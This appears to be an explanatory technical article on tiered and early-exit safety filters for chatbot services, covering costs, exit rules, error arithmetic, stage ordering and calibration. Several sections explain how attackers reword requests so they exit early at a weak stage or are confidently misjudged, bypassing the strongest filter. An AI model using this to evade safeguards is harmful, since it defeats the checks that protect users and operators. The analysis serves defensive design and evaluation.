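# Blind Spots in Tiered and Early-Exit Safety Filters

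## What a tiered safety filter is and why services use one

A tiered safety filter is a chain of automatic checks that an AI service uses to stop harmful requests and answers. A cheap check runs on all traffic, and a more expensive, more accurate one runs only on what the cheap one forwards. Services built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) use these chains mainly to save money, because a good filter is often itself a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, estimates that checking every interaction with a second, comparably capable model can as much as double the cost of running the service.

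Suppose a user asks a chatbot why it is dangerous to mix certain cleaning products. Before the chatbot answers, a small filter processes the question and returns a score, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how likely the text is to be harmful. The question mentions toxic gas, so the score comes out at 0.4. The operator has set this filter's threshold at 0.2, and any text that scores above the threshold counts as flagged. The service does not refuse yet. It sends the question to a larger, slower filter, which returns 0.03, well under its own threshold, and the chatbot answers. A request for a lasagne recipe that arrives in the same second scores 0.001 at the small filter and goes straight to the chatbot. The larger filter never runs on it. (The numbers are made up, but the route is typical.)

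Each filter in the chain is a stage, or tier. A cascade is a chain in which one stage's result decides whether the next one runs. Escalating an input means sending it to the next stage. The lasagne request made an early exit, which means it got a final decision before the last stage ran. All of the savings come from early exits, but they can also let harmful text get past a service without its best filter ever running.

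A miss is a harmful input that a filter allows, and a false positive is a harmless input that it flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that a filter or a whole chain allows, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives. These soon matter on a large service, where a 1% false-positive rate on a million harmless requests leaves 10,000 legitimate questions unanswered. A blind spot is a whole class of harmful inputs that a chain allows, either because no stage can read them or even though one of its stages would have caught them.

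Filters also differ in what they examine. An input filter examines the user's request, an output filter examines the model's answer, and an exchange classifier judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic moved to an exchange classifier after testers found jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent) whose answers looked innocent unless read alongside the question. A probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes as it handles a conversation, rather than text. Services mix these types. OpenAI (2026), describing the safeguards on two of its GPT-5.6 models, lists classifiers that read activations and can intervene while the model is still writing, alongside scans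 of certain conversations that block unsafe output in real time.

### Three exit rules

What a stage may do with its score is a separate design choice from how good the score is. Three rules cover most systems.

| Exit rule | What a stage before the last may decide | What the last stage may decide | Early exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-block pipeline | Block, or pass on | Block or allow | Only to block |
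| Escalate-on-flag cascade | Allow, or escalate | Block or allow | Only to allow |
| Confidence-band cascade | Block, allow or escalate | Block or allow | To block or to allow |

An any-block pipeline allows an input only if every stage clears it, so a flag from any one stage blocks it. The cleaning-products question went through an escalate-on-flag cascade, which sends an input to the next stage if the current one flags it and otherwise allows it without further checks. A flag in such a cascade does not necessarily mean that the input is harmful. For example, Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI system whose fast first tier only determines whether a text is about biology, while the second tier makes the harder judgement of whether it is dangerous.

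A confidence-band cascade has two thresholds at each stage before the last. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a probe scores each request first. The service allows the request if the score is at or below the lower threshold τ₁, acts on it as harmful if the score is at or above the upper threshold τ₂, and lets an LLM decide if the score falls between them. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule in GuardChain, which runs a list of text patterns, then a small classifier on a CPU, then a neural network on a GPU. By default, a stage allows requests that score below 0.35, blocks those above 0.65 and escalates the rest. The delivery company DoorDash filters its chat messages in a similar way. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how fast in-house models filter the obvious cases and an LLM scores the nuanced ones. This system replaced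 a costly LLM-only pipeline and handles millions of messages a day.

The other two rules are limiting cases of the band. If τ₂ is above every possible score, no early stage can block, and the rule becomes escalate-on-flag. Any-block results when τ₁ is below every possible score, so that no early stage can allow. Operators can therefore adjust the thresholds continuously rather than choose among three separate designs, and the settings determine which of a stage's errors a later stage can still correct.

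### What a cascade costs

For two stages the arithmetic is short. Let *c₁* be the cost of running stage one on a request, *c₂* the cost of running stage two, and *p* the share of requests that stage one escalates. Every request pays for stage one and only the escalated ones pay for stage two:

average cost = *c₁* + *p* × *c₂*

In Anthropic's two-stage system of January 2026, for example, the second stage was a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was an internal model about a third of that size and cost, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Roughly 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If the second stage costs 1 unit per request, the average cost per request is 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 units, or 77% of the average.

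The paper's headline saving for this system is larger, a factor of 5.4, but only part of it comes from the cascade. The 5.4 is measured against an older exchange classifier, and replacing that classifier with the newer second stage alone gave a factor of 3. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, compared with the 2.3 that the formula predicts (1 divided by 0.43). All these figures are rounded, which probably explains some of the gap.

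A cascade costs less than running its stronger stage alone only while *p* stays below 1 − *c₁*/*c₂*, which in this example means that fewer than two in three requests escalate. Because the first stage costs a third as much as the second, reducing escalation cannot bring the average cost below 0.33, and going lower would require a cheaper first stage.

Anthropic's production version then replaced the first-stage model with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), against about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters, so *c₁* is close to zero. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives an average of about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth of 0.43, matching the eightfold reduction they report. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation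 Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the work, the first generation of these filters adds 23.7% to the computation required and the new system adds about 1%.

The share escalated depends on the traffic and the threshold as well as on the filters, so one service's figure is a poor guide to another's. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a filter of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion. On a benchmark called PolyGuard, 43% of prompts and 35% of responses went to the larger model at one confidence threshold, and 62% and 58% at a stricter one, which also improved detection. Those shares are several times Anthropic's. A benchmark full of hard cases sends more to the larger model than ordinary chatbot traffic does, since most of that traffic is simple requests, such as one for a lasagne recipe.

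Besides costing less, a tiered filter can refuse fewer harmless requests. If the first stage in the worked example had blocked everything it flagged, the service would have refused one request in ten. Because a flag leads only to a second check, Cunningham and colleagues could set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data and let the second stage clear harmless requests. The production version refused 0.05% of traffic. A cascade can also make fewer errors than its strongest stage alone. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe backed by the LLM Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

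*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a new check that takes little extra compute, in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of each conversation right after responding. The conversation is still in the model's working memory, so the check adds only a brief instruction and a few words of output. On the model Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic uses it as an additional layer. If it were instead the only gate to the stronger classifier, the 22% it missed would exit early and never reach that classifier.

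### Where the idea comes from

The design is older than chatbots. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, wanted to find faces in images at video speed on an ordinary desktop computer. Their detector moves a window across the image at many positions and sizes and decides whether each window holds a face. Almost none do, so the first stage makes only two simple brightness comparisons, one of which checks whether the strip across the eyes is darker than the cheeks below. Viola and Jones tuned this stage to keep every face in their validation data while letting through 40% of the non-faces. Any window that fails a stage is rejected immediately, and any that passes goes on to a slightly more complex stage. The full detector had 38 stages and more than 6,000 such comparisons (called features), but it evaluated only about 10 per window on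 average. It ran about 15 times faster than an earlier detector by Rowley and colleagues, who had already used a fast network to pick out regions for a slow one.

The same design with "harmful" in place of "face" is an escalate-on-flag cascade, and the cost formula still applies. With more stages, each stage's cost is multiplied by the share of inputs that reach it, so the formula becomes *c₁* + *p₁c₂* + *p₁p₂c₃*, and so on.

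In the journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, Viola and Jones (2004) also explain how error rates combine along the chain. The share of faces that the whole cascade keeps is the product of the shares that its stages keep, and the same holds for non-faces. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces together keep 0.99¹⁰ of them, about 90%. If each stage also keeps 30% of non-faces, a poor rate for a single classifier, the chain still keeps only 0.30¹⁰ of them, about 0.0006%.

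The same multiplication applies to faces, and no later stage can recover one that an earlier stage rejected. If each of ten stages loses 1% of the faces it receives, together they lose about 10%. To keep 99% of faces, each stage would have to keep 99.9%. This is why Viola and Jones called the false-negative rate (the miss rate, in safety-filter terms) the key measure of such a scheme. The rates being multiplied must be measured on the inputs that actually reach each stage. The non-faces that reach stage five are the ones that look most like faces, so a rate measured on ordinary images can't be used here.

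Researchers later used the same approach to save computation inside a single neural network. A network processes an input layer by layer, and according to *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025), the early layers extract enough from an easy input for a confident answer. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added side branches where an input could leave the network. Each branch produces a probability for every possible label. If the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, falls below a threshold, the network returns the most likely label and skips the remaining layers. In a small network for handwritten digits, 94% of inputs left at the first branch, and the network ran about five times faster with no loss of accuracy. In a much deeper network for photographs, 41% left at the first branch, the network ran 1.9 times faster, and accuracy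 fell from 80.7% to 79.2%. A BranchyNet branch can return any label early, so it follows the confidence-band rule, whereas the face detector could exit early only with "no face".

Both systems depend on an assumption that fails for safety filters, which is that inputs do not adapt to the detector. A stage that keeps 99% of the faces in a fair sample should keep about 99% of similar faces next year, because faces do not change in response to it. But someone who wants harmful help from a chatbot can try many versions of a request, notice which ones get through and then send only those. The first stage may catch almost none of that person's requests, whatever share it caught on the test set. Engineers call any difference between the inputs a filter was trained on and those it receives in use a distribution shift, and here an opponent causes the shift on purpose.

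Large services routinely face this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes sophisticated actors who continuously test its safeguards and look for ways round them. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes Google has since deployed on Gemini, report that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence.

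## How exit rules and stage order decide what gets through

Someone who tries many versions of a request is looking for one that the whole chain allows. The exit rule affects which inputs get through as much as the filters do. Two chains with the same filters and thresholds can let through very different amounts of harmful text if their exit rules differ.

### What each rule allows

Suppose two filters have fixed thresholds. Let *A₁* be the set of inputs that the first filter would allow if it ran, and *A₂* the corresponding set for the second. Both sets contain some harmful inputs, because no filter is perfect.

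In an any-block pipeline, an input gets through only if both filters allow it, so the allowed set is the intersection, *A₁* ∩ *A₂*. In an escalate-on-flag cascade, filter two runs only on inputs that filter one flags, and it can clear them. An input therefore gets through if at least one filter would allow it, which makes the allowed set the union, *A₁* ∪ *A₂*.

Suppose each filter misses 10% of harmful inputs and the misses are independent, so a miss by one filter doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. The any-block pipeline misses a harmful input only if both filters miss it, which happens 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. The cascade blocks a harmful input only if both filters flag it, which happens 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time, so it misses 19%, nineteen times as many as the any-block pipeline with the same two filters.

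Operators accept this because the cascade refuses fewer harmless inputs. If each filter flags 5% of harmless inputs, again independently, the any-block pipeline refuses 9.75% of them and the cascade refuses 0.25%.

A third filter of the same quality widens the difference, bringing the miss rate to 0.1% for the any-block pipeline and 27.1% for the escalate-on-flag cascade. However good the new filter is, an extra stage can only shrink the set of inputs that an any-block pipeline allows, and can only enlarge the set that a cascade allows. Replacing a weak stage with a better one helps a cascade, but the cascade's miss rate can never fall below the highest miss rate among its stages.

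Doctors face the same choice when they combine diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists three rules that correspond to the three exit rules. "Believe the positive" requires only one positive test for a diagnosis, "believe the negative" requires both tests to be positive, and "believe the extreme" runs the second test only if the first is indeterminate. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that if only people with a positive first test get the second one, a poor first test damages the whole sequence even when the second is excellent. Detection rates multiply here as they did in the face detector. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, which recommends testing in series for neglected tropical diseases, gives an example in which a test that detects 95% of cases is followed by one that detects 80%. Together they detect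 76%, fewer than either alone, but the series has higher specificity, which means fewer false alarms.

A confidence-band cascade lets an input through if filter one confidently allows it, or if filter one is unsure and filter two allows it. Suppose filter one confidently blocks 80% of harmful inputs, confidently allows 4% and escalates the other 16%, and filter two misses 10% of the harmful inputs it receives. The cascade then misses 4% + 0.16 × 10% = 5.6% of harmful inputs, and improving filter two cannot bring that below 4%.

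Independence is a more convenient assumption than a realistic one. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, medical researchers commonly assume it because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on one another. Without it, if two filters each miss 10%, the combined miss rate could be from 0% to 10% in an any-block pipeline and from 10% to 20% in an escalate-on-flag cascade. Filters that make the same mistakes (discussed in a later section) push both rates towards 10%, so the 1% result is more sensitive to the independence assumption than the cascade's result.

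### Why swapping two stages often changes only the cost

Under both the any-block and the escalate-on-flag rule, swapping two fixed filters changes how much computation the chain uses but not any verdict, because the order of sets doesn't affect their union or intersection. Database researchers, who study how to order a query's filters to minimize computation, call such filters commutative (for example, Condon, Deshpande and colleagues, 2009, *Algorithms for Distributional and Adversarial Pipelined Filter Ordering Problems*).

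In an escalate-on-flag cascade, stage order can greatly change the average compute per request without changing which requests are allowed. Suppose a small filter uses 1 unit of compute per request and flags 10% of traffic, while a large one uses 10 units and flags 2%. Running the small filter first uses an average of 1 + 0.10 × 10 = 2 units per request. Running the large one first uses 10 + 0.02 × 1 = 10.02 units.

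Moving the large filter to the front, so that it examines every request, therefore doesn't close the small filter's blind spots. If only the large filter recognises a request as harmful, its flag sends the request to the small filter, which clears it. The operator does gain a record that the two filters disagreed, which is useful for finding the blind spot. To close it, the operator has to let the large filter block on its own or lower the small filter's threshold.

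Reordering fixed filters is different from retraining them in a new order. Viola and Jones trained each stage of their face detector on the non-faces that earlier stages had wrongly accepted, so each stage specialised in the errors of those before it. Shuffling the finished stages would slow the detector but not change which image windows it accepts. Retraining the stages in a different order would produce different filters, and so different verdicts. Engineers also usually set a low threshold for whichever filter runs first, so moving a filter often means changing its threshold, which can change the verdicts too.

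### When order changes the verdict

The argument above holds only if every stage gives the same yes-or-no answer to the same input, wherever the stage runs in the chain. Several common designs don't meet that condition.

With confidence bands, the order of the stages matters because what a stage can decide depends on its position. An early filter can decide only when it is confident, while the last filter must decide everything that reaches it. Suppose there are two filters, A and B. Whichever runs first uses the default band from Majhi and colleagues' GuardChain, allowing requests that score below 0.35, blocking those above 0.65, and passing the rest on. Whichever runs last blocks anything above 0.5. Here are four harmful requests with invented scores.

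| Score from A | Score from B | Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | Allow | Block |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Allow | Allow |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | Block | Block |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | Block | Allow |

If filter A scores a request at 0.20 and filter B scores it at 0.90, both scores are confident but give opposite verdicts, so the filter that runs first determines the outcome. If the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, the verdicts are still opposite but neither score is confident, so the filter that runs last determines the outcome. If only one score is confident, that filter's verdict stands whether it runs first or last.

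Such disagreements can be common. On one test set, Majhi and colleagues found that only 23% of the errors made by two of their classifiers overlapped. On the rest, one classifier was right and the other wrong, so the outcome can depend on which runs first. The pair 0.20 and 0.90 is the worrying one for a defender, because a filter that would have confidently blocked the request never runs.

Order also matters when a stage changes the text, such as by translating it, decoding it or stripping out odd characters. If a harm filter runs before the decoder, it receives the encoded message, which it may not be able to interpret. But cleaning the text first is not always better, because it can remove the unusual characters that a later filter uses to detect disguised text.

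Some chains use a stage's output as a label that selects what runs next. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless case from a system that routes questions to specialist models. A question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science, and both labels apply because the threshold is 0.5. The system follows the first matching rule in order of priority. The question goes to the mathematics model because the mathematics rule ranks higher, even though the science score is much stronger.

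Firewall engineers have long known a version of this problem called shadowing, in which a higher rule covers every case meant for a lower one, so the lower rule never applies. Firewall rules test exact facts such as an address, so software can find the overlaps in advance. Liu and colleagues argue that no such check can work for classifiers without knowledge of the inputs they will receive, and they suggest running test questions through the live system. For labels based on text similarity, they describe a partial fix: rescaling the competing scores so that they add up to 1. Only one label can then exceed 0.5, and the order of those rules stops mattering. The system they study also accepts a jailbreak detector as another kind of label. If the jailbreak rule sits below a topic rule, it never applies to a jailbreak that also matches the topic. Their examples put the security check first.

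Finally, stages may receive different context. An input filter runs before there is an answer, and an exchange classifier needs the answer, so the two aren't interchangeable. Even two filters that classify the same conversation may receive different parts of it. If an early stage passes on only the passage it flagged, the next stage classifies that passage without its surroundings. If that second filter ran first, it would receive the whole conversation and might produce a different result.

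### How much worse a cascade is than its last stage

The last stage is usually the best filter in the chain, so the natural baseline is that filter run alone on every input. The cascade's excess error is its error rate minus the baseline's.

In a two-stage filter, let *x* be the share of inputs that exit at stage one. On those inputs, stage one has error rate *e*, and the last stage would have had error rate *l* if it had run. On the inputs that escalate, the last stage has error rate *r*.

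error of the cascade = *x* × *e* + (1 − *x*) × *r*

error of the last stage alone = *x* × *l* + (1 − *x*) × *r*

excess error = *x* × (*e* − *l*)

The escalated inputs cancel, because the last stage decides them either way. Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, give this two-stage form. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, extend it to any number of stages, where the excess is the sum of one such term for every stage before the last:

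excess error = *x₁*(*e₁* − *l₁*) + *x₂*(*e₂* − *l₂*) + …

Here *xᵢ* is the share of inputs that exit at stage *i*, *eᵢ* is that stage's error rate on them, and *lᵢ* is the last stage's error rate on the same inputs. The identity doesn't assume independence and holds for any filters and any traffic.

A pipeline's excess miss rate is its miss rate on harmful inputs minus the rate its last stage would have alone. It equals the share of harmful inputs that exit early, multiplied by the difference between the error rate of those exits, *e*, and the last stage's error rate on the same inputs. In an escalate-on-flag cascade, every early exit is an allow, so every harmful input that exits early is a miss and *e* = 1. The excess is then the share of harmful inputs that exit early and that the last stage would have caught, so the cascade can never miss fewer than its last stage would alone. With two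 independent filters that each miss 10%, the excess is 0.10 × (1 − 0.10) = 9 percentage points, which raises the miss rate from 10% to 19%. In an any-block pipeline, every early exit is a block, so *e* = 0 on harmful inputs and the excess is zero or negative. With the same two filters, it is 0.90 × (0 − 0.10) = −9 points, which lowers the miss rate from 10% to 1%.

Operators can't calculate *l* from their ordinary logs because the last stage never runs on inputs that exit early. To estimate it, they have to run the last stage on a sample of those inputs.

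### When a cascade beats its last stage

The excess is negative whenever the early stages do better than the last stage on the inputs they keep. This can happen even when an early filter is weaker overall, because it keeps only the inputs that are easy for it.

Kolawole and colleagues built cascades that run several small models at each level and stop when enough of them agree. On most of the image and language tasks they tried, the cascades were one or two percentage points more accurate than the best single model. The researchers credit part of this gain to combining several models, so early exits alone don't account for all of it.

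Sun and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the same identity. They assume that the last stage is at least as accurate as each early stage on the inputs that exit there, and strictly more accurate for at least one stage. The cascade must then do worse than the last stage alone, even without an attacker. They call the assumption mild, but the results of Kolawole and colleagues suggest that it often fails on ordinary data. It holds for harmful inputs in an escalate-on-flag cascade, because an early stage is wrong about every harmful input it lets exit.

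A single error rate can hide an increase in missed harmful requests. Suppose a last stage misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. Run alone on a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, it makes 100 misses and 9,990 false positives. Suppose an earlier filter, added under the escalate-on-flag rule, also misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. If the two stages' errors are independent, the cascade makes 190 misses and about 500 false positives. Total errors fall from 10,090 to about 690, but nearly twice as many harmful requests get through.

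Kolawole and colleagues prove a guarantee that has the same problem. They call an exit rule safe if the probability that an input exits early and gets the wrong answer is at most a small number ε, and they show that the cascade's error is then at most ε above that of the last stage. In the example above, a first stage that allowed every request would be wrong on only 0.1% of traffic, so it would count as safe with ε set at 1%. A safety filter needs the bound to hold on harmful inputs alone, and setting the threshold for that requires enough harmful examples. Kolawole and colleagues typically set their threshold from about 100 examples, and a random sample of 100 requests from this traffic would probably contain no harmful ones.

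*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta et al., 2023) derives the ideal escalation rule for two models. The first model should pass an input to the second when the second's chance of being right is higher by enough to justify the extra computation. Most cascades use only the first model's confidence, which doesn't measure whether the second would do better. The paper shows that confidence alone works well if the second model is about equally accurate on all inputs, and in particular if it is nearly always right.

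Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations where escalating inputs based on the first model's confidence alone can go wrong. If the second model is a specialist, it may receive inputs outside its speciality and do worse on them than the first. If the correct labels are noisy, the cascade may escalate inputs on which neither model can do better than chance. And under distribution shift, the first model's confidence may no longer track its accuracy. All three can occur in a safety cascade. For example, the last stage may cover only one kind of harm, or reviewers may disagree about borderline requests. Applying the ideal rule exactly would require running the second model on every input, so the researchers instead train a small extra model on past examples to estimate the difference between the two models' chances of being correct. They found that this helped in all three situations.

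### How the excess grows under attack

Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker can enlarge a term *x* × (*e* − *l*) in two ways.

One is to make more inputs exit early, which raises *x*. In the escalate-on-flag example, 10% of harmful inputs exited at stage one, and the last stage would have caught nine in ten of them. If attackers reword their requests until 40% exit there, and the last stage could still catch nine in ten, the excess miss rate rises from 9 to 36 percentage points even though the last stage has not gotten worse.

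The other is to make the early stage do worse on the inputs that exit, so that the gap *e* − *l* widens. In the confidence-band example, stage one decided 84% of harmful inputs, blocking 80% and allowing 4%, and the chain missed 5.6%. If the last stage would miss 10% of any group of harmful inputs, the chain did 4.4 points better than the last stage alone. Suppose attackers find wordings that stage one confidently misjudges, so that it now blocks 40% and allows 44%. It still escalates 16% of harmful inputs, so an operator who watched only that rate would not notice the change. But the chain now misses 44% + 1.6% = 45.6%, which is 35.6 points worse than the last stage alone.

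In their experiments Sun and colleagues found that attacks aimed at a whole cascade could degrade both its accuracy and its cost savings.

The excess measures only the harm caused by tiering, so a chain with zero excess can still have a very high miss rate. For example, an attack that defeats every stage equally leaves the excess at zero, because the last stage would have failed on its own too.

Both mechanisms undermine results measured on ordinary data. Kolawole and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to an input can make a classifier confidently wrong, but they infer from the good performance of confidence rules in practice that such inputs are often rare. That inference is reasonable for sorting photographs but not for a safety filter, because attackers search for such inputs.

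### The cheapest order

Since the order of commutative filters affects only how much compute they use, an operator can choose the order that uses the least. For independent filters in an any-block pipeline, the operator can find this order by dividing each filter's compute use by the probability that it blocks an input, then sorting the filters from the lowest result to the highest. Condon and colleagues trace this rule to several earlier groups, including Simon and Kadane, and Ibaraki and Kameda.

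*Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) gives a short proof that compares two neighbouring filters, A and B. Let *c* be a filter's cost and *b* its probability of blocking. Running A and then B costs *c*(A) + (1 − *b*(A)) × *c*(B) on average, and the opposite order costs *c*(B) + (1 − *b*(B)) × *c*(A). The first sum is smaller when *c*(A)/*b*(A) is smaller than *c*(B)/*b*(B). Swapping A and B doesn't affect later filters, because they receive the same share of inputs either way. Any order that doesn't run filters from lowest to highest *c*/*b* has a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping such pairs until none is left gives the order with the lowest average cost.

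Suppose a word list uses 1 unit of compute and blocks 5% of inputs, a small classifier uses 2 and blocks 40%, and a large model uses 20 and blocks 50%. The ratios of compute to blocking rate are 20, 5 and 40, so the classifier should run first, then the word list, then the large model. The last column below repeats the calculation with every blocking rate divided by 100.

| Order | Average cost | Average cost if blocking is 100 times rarer |
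|---|---|---|
| Classifier, word list, large model (the rule) | 14.0 | 22.91 |
| Word list, classifier, large model (cheapest first) | 14.3 | 22.91 |
| Large model, classifier, word list (most selective first) | 21.3 | 22.98 |

Paranjape and colleagues saw the same pattern in 500 simulated pipelines of 50 filters each. The rule always required the least processing. Sorting only by how much processing each filter needs was consistently a little worse, and sorting only by selectivity occasionally required far more. But the last column is closer to a chatbot's traffic. When nearly all messages are harmless, nearly all of them have to pass every filter in an any-block pipeline, so no order saves much processing.

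An escalate-on-flag cascade stops at the first filter that allows an input, so the rule uses the probability of allowing instead. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of sequential testing research, gives both versions. In the earlier example, the small filter cost 1 and allowed 90% of traffic, and the large one cost 10 and allowed 98%, which gives ratios of 1.1 and 10.2. On mostly harmless traffic, every filter allows nearly everything, so the ratios are close to the costs, which is why services put the lowest-cost filter first.

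Both versions assume that filters act independently and that the operator knows their rates. If results can depend on one another in arbitrary ways, finding the best order is NP-complete, according to Ünlüyurt, so no known method is fast in every case. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) treats the ordering problem as solved only when how much computation each filter needs and its pass rate are known exactly. Larch, a current system described in *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026), estimates both as it runs. It updates its estimates after every answer from a language-model filter and reorders the remaining filters for each row of data. This is harmless for commutative filters because the verdicts stay the same, but in a confidence-band cascade it could change which inputs get through.

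Ordering the stages to minimise average computation does not protect against an attacker, because the averages come almost entirely from harmless traffic. A hundred successful attacks among a million requests barely change a stage's blocking rate, so the order that needs the least computation is the same with or without them.

Researchers have studied adversarial versions of the problem, but their adversaries try to increase the work of testing, whereas an attacker on a chatbot tries to get an item past every filter. In *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026), an adversary picks the tests' probabilities, and the goal is to limit the expected cost in the worst case. Condon and colleagues analyse a game in which an adversary secretly decides which filters will reject an item, to make the system waste as much work as possible before the rejection. They note that this adversary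 would never let an item pass every filter, because every filter would then have had to run anyway and no work would be wasted.

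## When the first stage is confidently wrong

A confidence-band cascade escalates only the inputs that a stage scores close to its threshold, where its confidence is low. This approach, called confidence-based deferral, works if most of the stage's errors fall among those inputs. Suppose a first stage would wrongly allow 100 harmful requests if it decided every case alone. If 90 of them score inside the band, they escalate, and a good last stage catches most of them. If 90 instead score below the band, the service allows them immediately, and improving the last stage can't prevent that. Testing the first stage on its own would give the same miss rate in both cases.

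### What calibration measures

A filter is calibrated if its scores match how often inputs turn out to be harmful. For example, about 20% of the inputs it scores at about 0.2 should be harmful. Expected calibration error is a common measure of the mismatch. To compute it, researchers group inputs by the filter's confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If the filter is 95% confident on a group but only 80% accurate, the gap is 15 percentage points.

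A filter can classify text accurately and still give unreliable confidence scores. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) covers guard models, which are language models trained to classify harmful text. On prompts from jailbreak attacks, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 (an accuracy measure defined below) of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Under attack, calibration was generally worse for users' prompts than for models' responses, which is a problem for input filters because they have only the prompt to classify.

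Developers can also design filters to be well calibrated. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates risk from the probabilities that the guarded model assigns to its possible next words. Its calibration error was about 2.5% on one dataset with one guarded model.

Good calibration doesn't rule out a blind spot. Suppose a filter scores 10,000 requests at 0.01 and 100 of them are harmful. Its calibration on these requests is perfect, but all 100 may use the same disguise, in which case the filter confidently allows every request of that kind. Calibration also depends on the traffic. If attackers discover the disguise and send another 10,000 such requests, just over half of the requests that score 0.01 will be harmful, even though the filter hasn't changed.

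### When confidence is enough

The ideal escalation rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues compares the two models' chances of being right. They also give a condition under which the first model's confidence can stand in for that comparison. Let η₁(*x*) be the probability that the first model is right about an input *x*, η₂(*x*) the same for the second model, and *c* the cost of running the second model, in the same units as errors. The ideal rule escalates *x* when

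η₂(*x*) − η₁(*x*) > *c*

A confidence rule ignores η₂ and escalates when η₁(*x*) is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this rule does as well as the ideal rule, at any given escalation rate, if sorting inputs by η₁ gives the same order as sorting them by η₁ − η₂. This condition holds in the case mentioned earlier, where the second model is equally reliable on every input.

When the second model's reliability varies between requests, the requests the first model is least confident about may not be the ones that benefit most from escalation. Suppose the first model has a 60% chance of being right about request A and an 80% chance for request B, while the second model's chances are 60% and 99%. A confidence rule escalates A before B, even though the second model is no better than the first on A and much better on B.

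The proof uses the true probabilities, but a working cascade has only its filters' scores. A filter that scores a harmful request at 0.03 gives a wrong verdict with 97% confidence. The true η₁ for that request is about 0, so a rule based on true probabilities would escalate it before almost anything else, while a rule based on the filter's score would escalate it almost last, even if the last stage is perfect.

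### GuardChain's stages and tests

GuardChain, the three-stage filter by Majhi and colleagues, shows how much this can matter. Its first stage is a list of regular expressions (regex), text patterns that match known signs of an attack. The second is a classifier that turns each prompt into numbers based on how often particular words and phrases appear, giving more weight to rare ones. A set of decision trees built with LightGBM then turns those numbers into a score. The third is Mamba-130M, a neural network with 130 million parameters that processes a prompt piece by piece while updating a running summary. The second stage passes prompts that score between 0.35 and 0.65 on to the third.

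The researchers combined nine public collections of prompts, including academic benchmarks, jailbreaks gathered by online communities and attacks generated by software. After removing duplicates, they had 43,523 prompts and built three tests from them.

The familiar test is a random split, so all nine sources appear in both training and test data. It has 5,924 prompts, 3,168 of them malicious. For the unfamiliar test, the training data come from four of the sources and the test data from the other five. This test has 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones. The obfuscated test has 5,924 prompts disguised by changes to individual characters.

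On the familiar test the cascade works as intended. The first two stages decide 98% of prompts, and only 1.9% reach the neural stage.

### Attacks that never reached the last stage

Majhi and colleagues report their results mainly as F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful inputs that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false positives + misses)

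A perfect filter scores 1. The formula gives no credit for correctly allowing harmless inputs, which makes it misleading on the unfamiliar test, where 97% of the prompts are malicious. A filter that flagged everything would score 0.985 there. The counts below give more detail, though some are calculated from the paper's rounded rates.

| Filter on the unfamiliar test | Attacks caught, of 3,196 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 | F1 |
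|---|---|---|---|
| Regex only | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Regex and word-frequency classifier | 889 | 3 | 0.435 |
| Full cascade | 1,286 | 7 | 0.573 |
| Neural stage alone | about 3,116 | 42 | 0.981 |
| Flagging everything | 3,196 | 100 | 0.985 |

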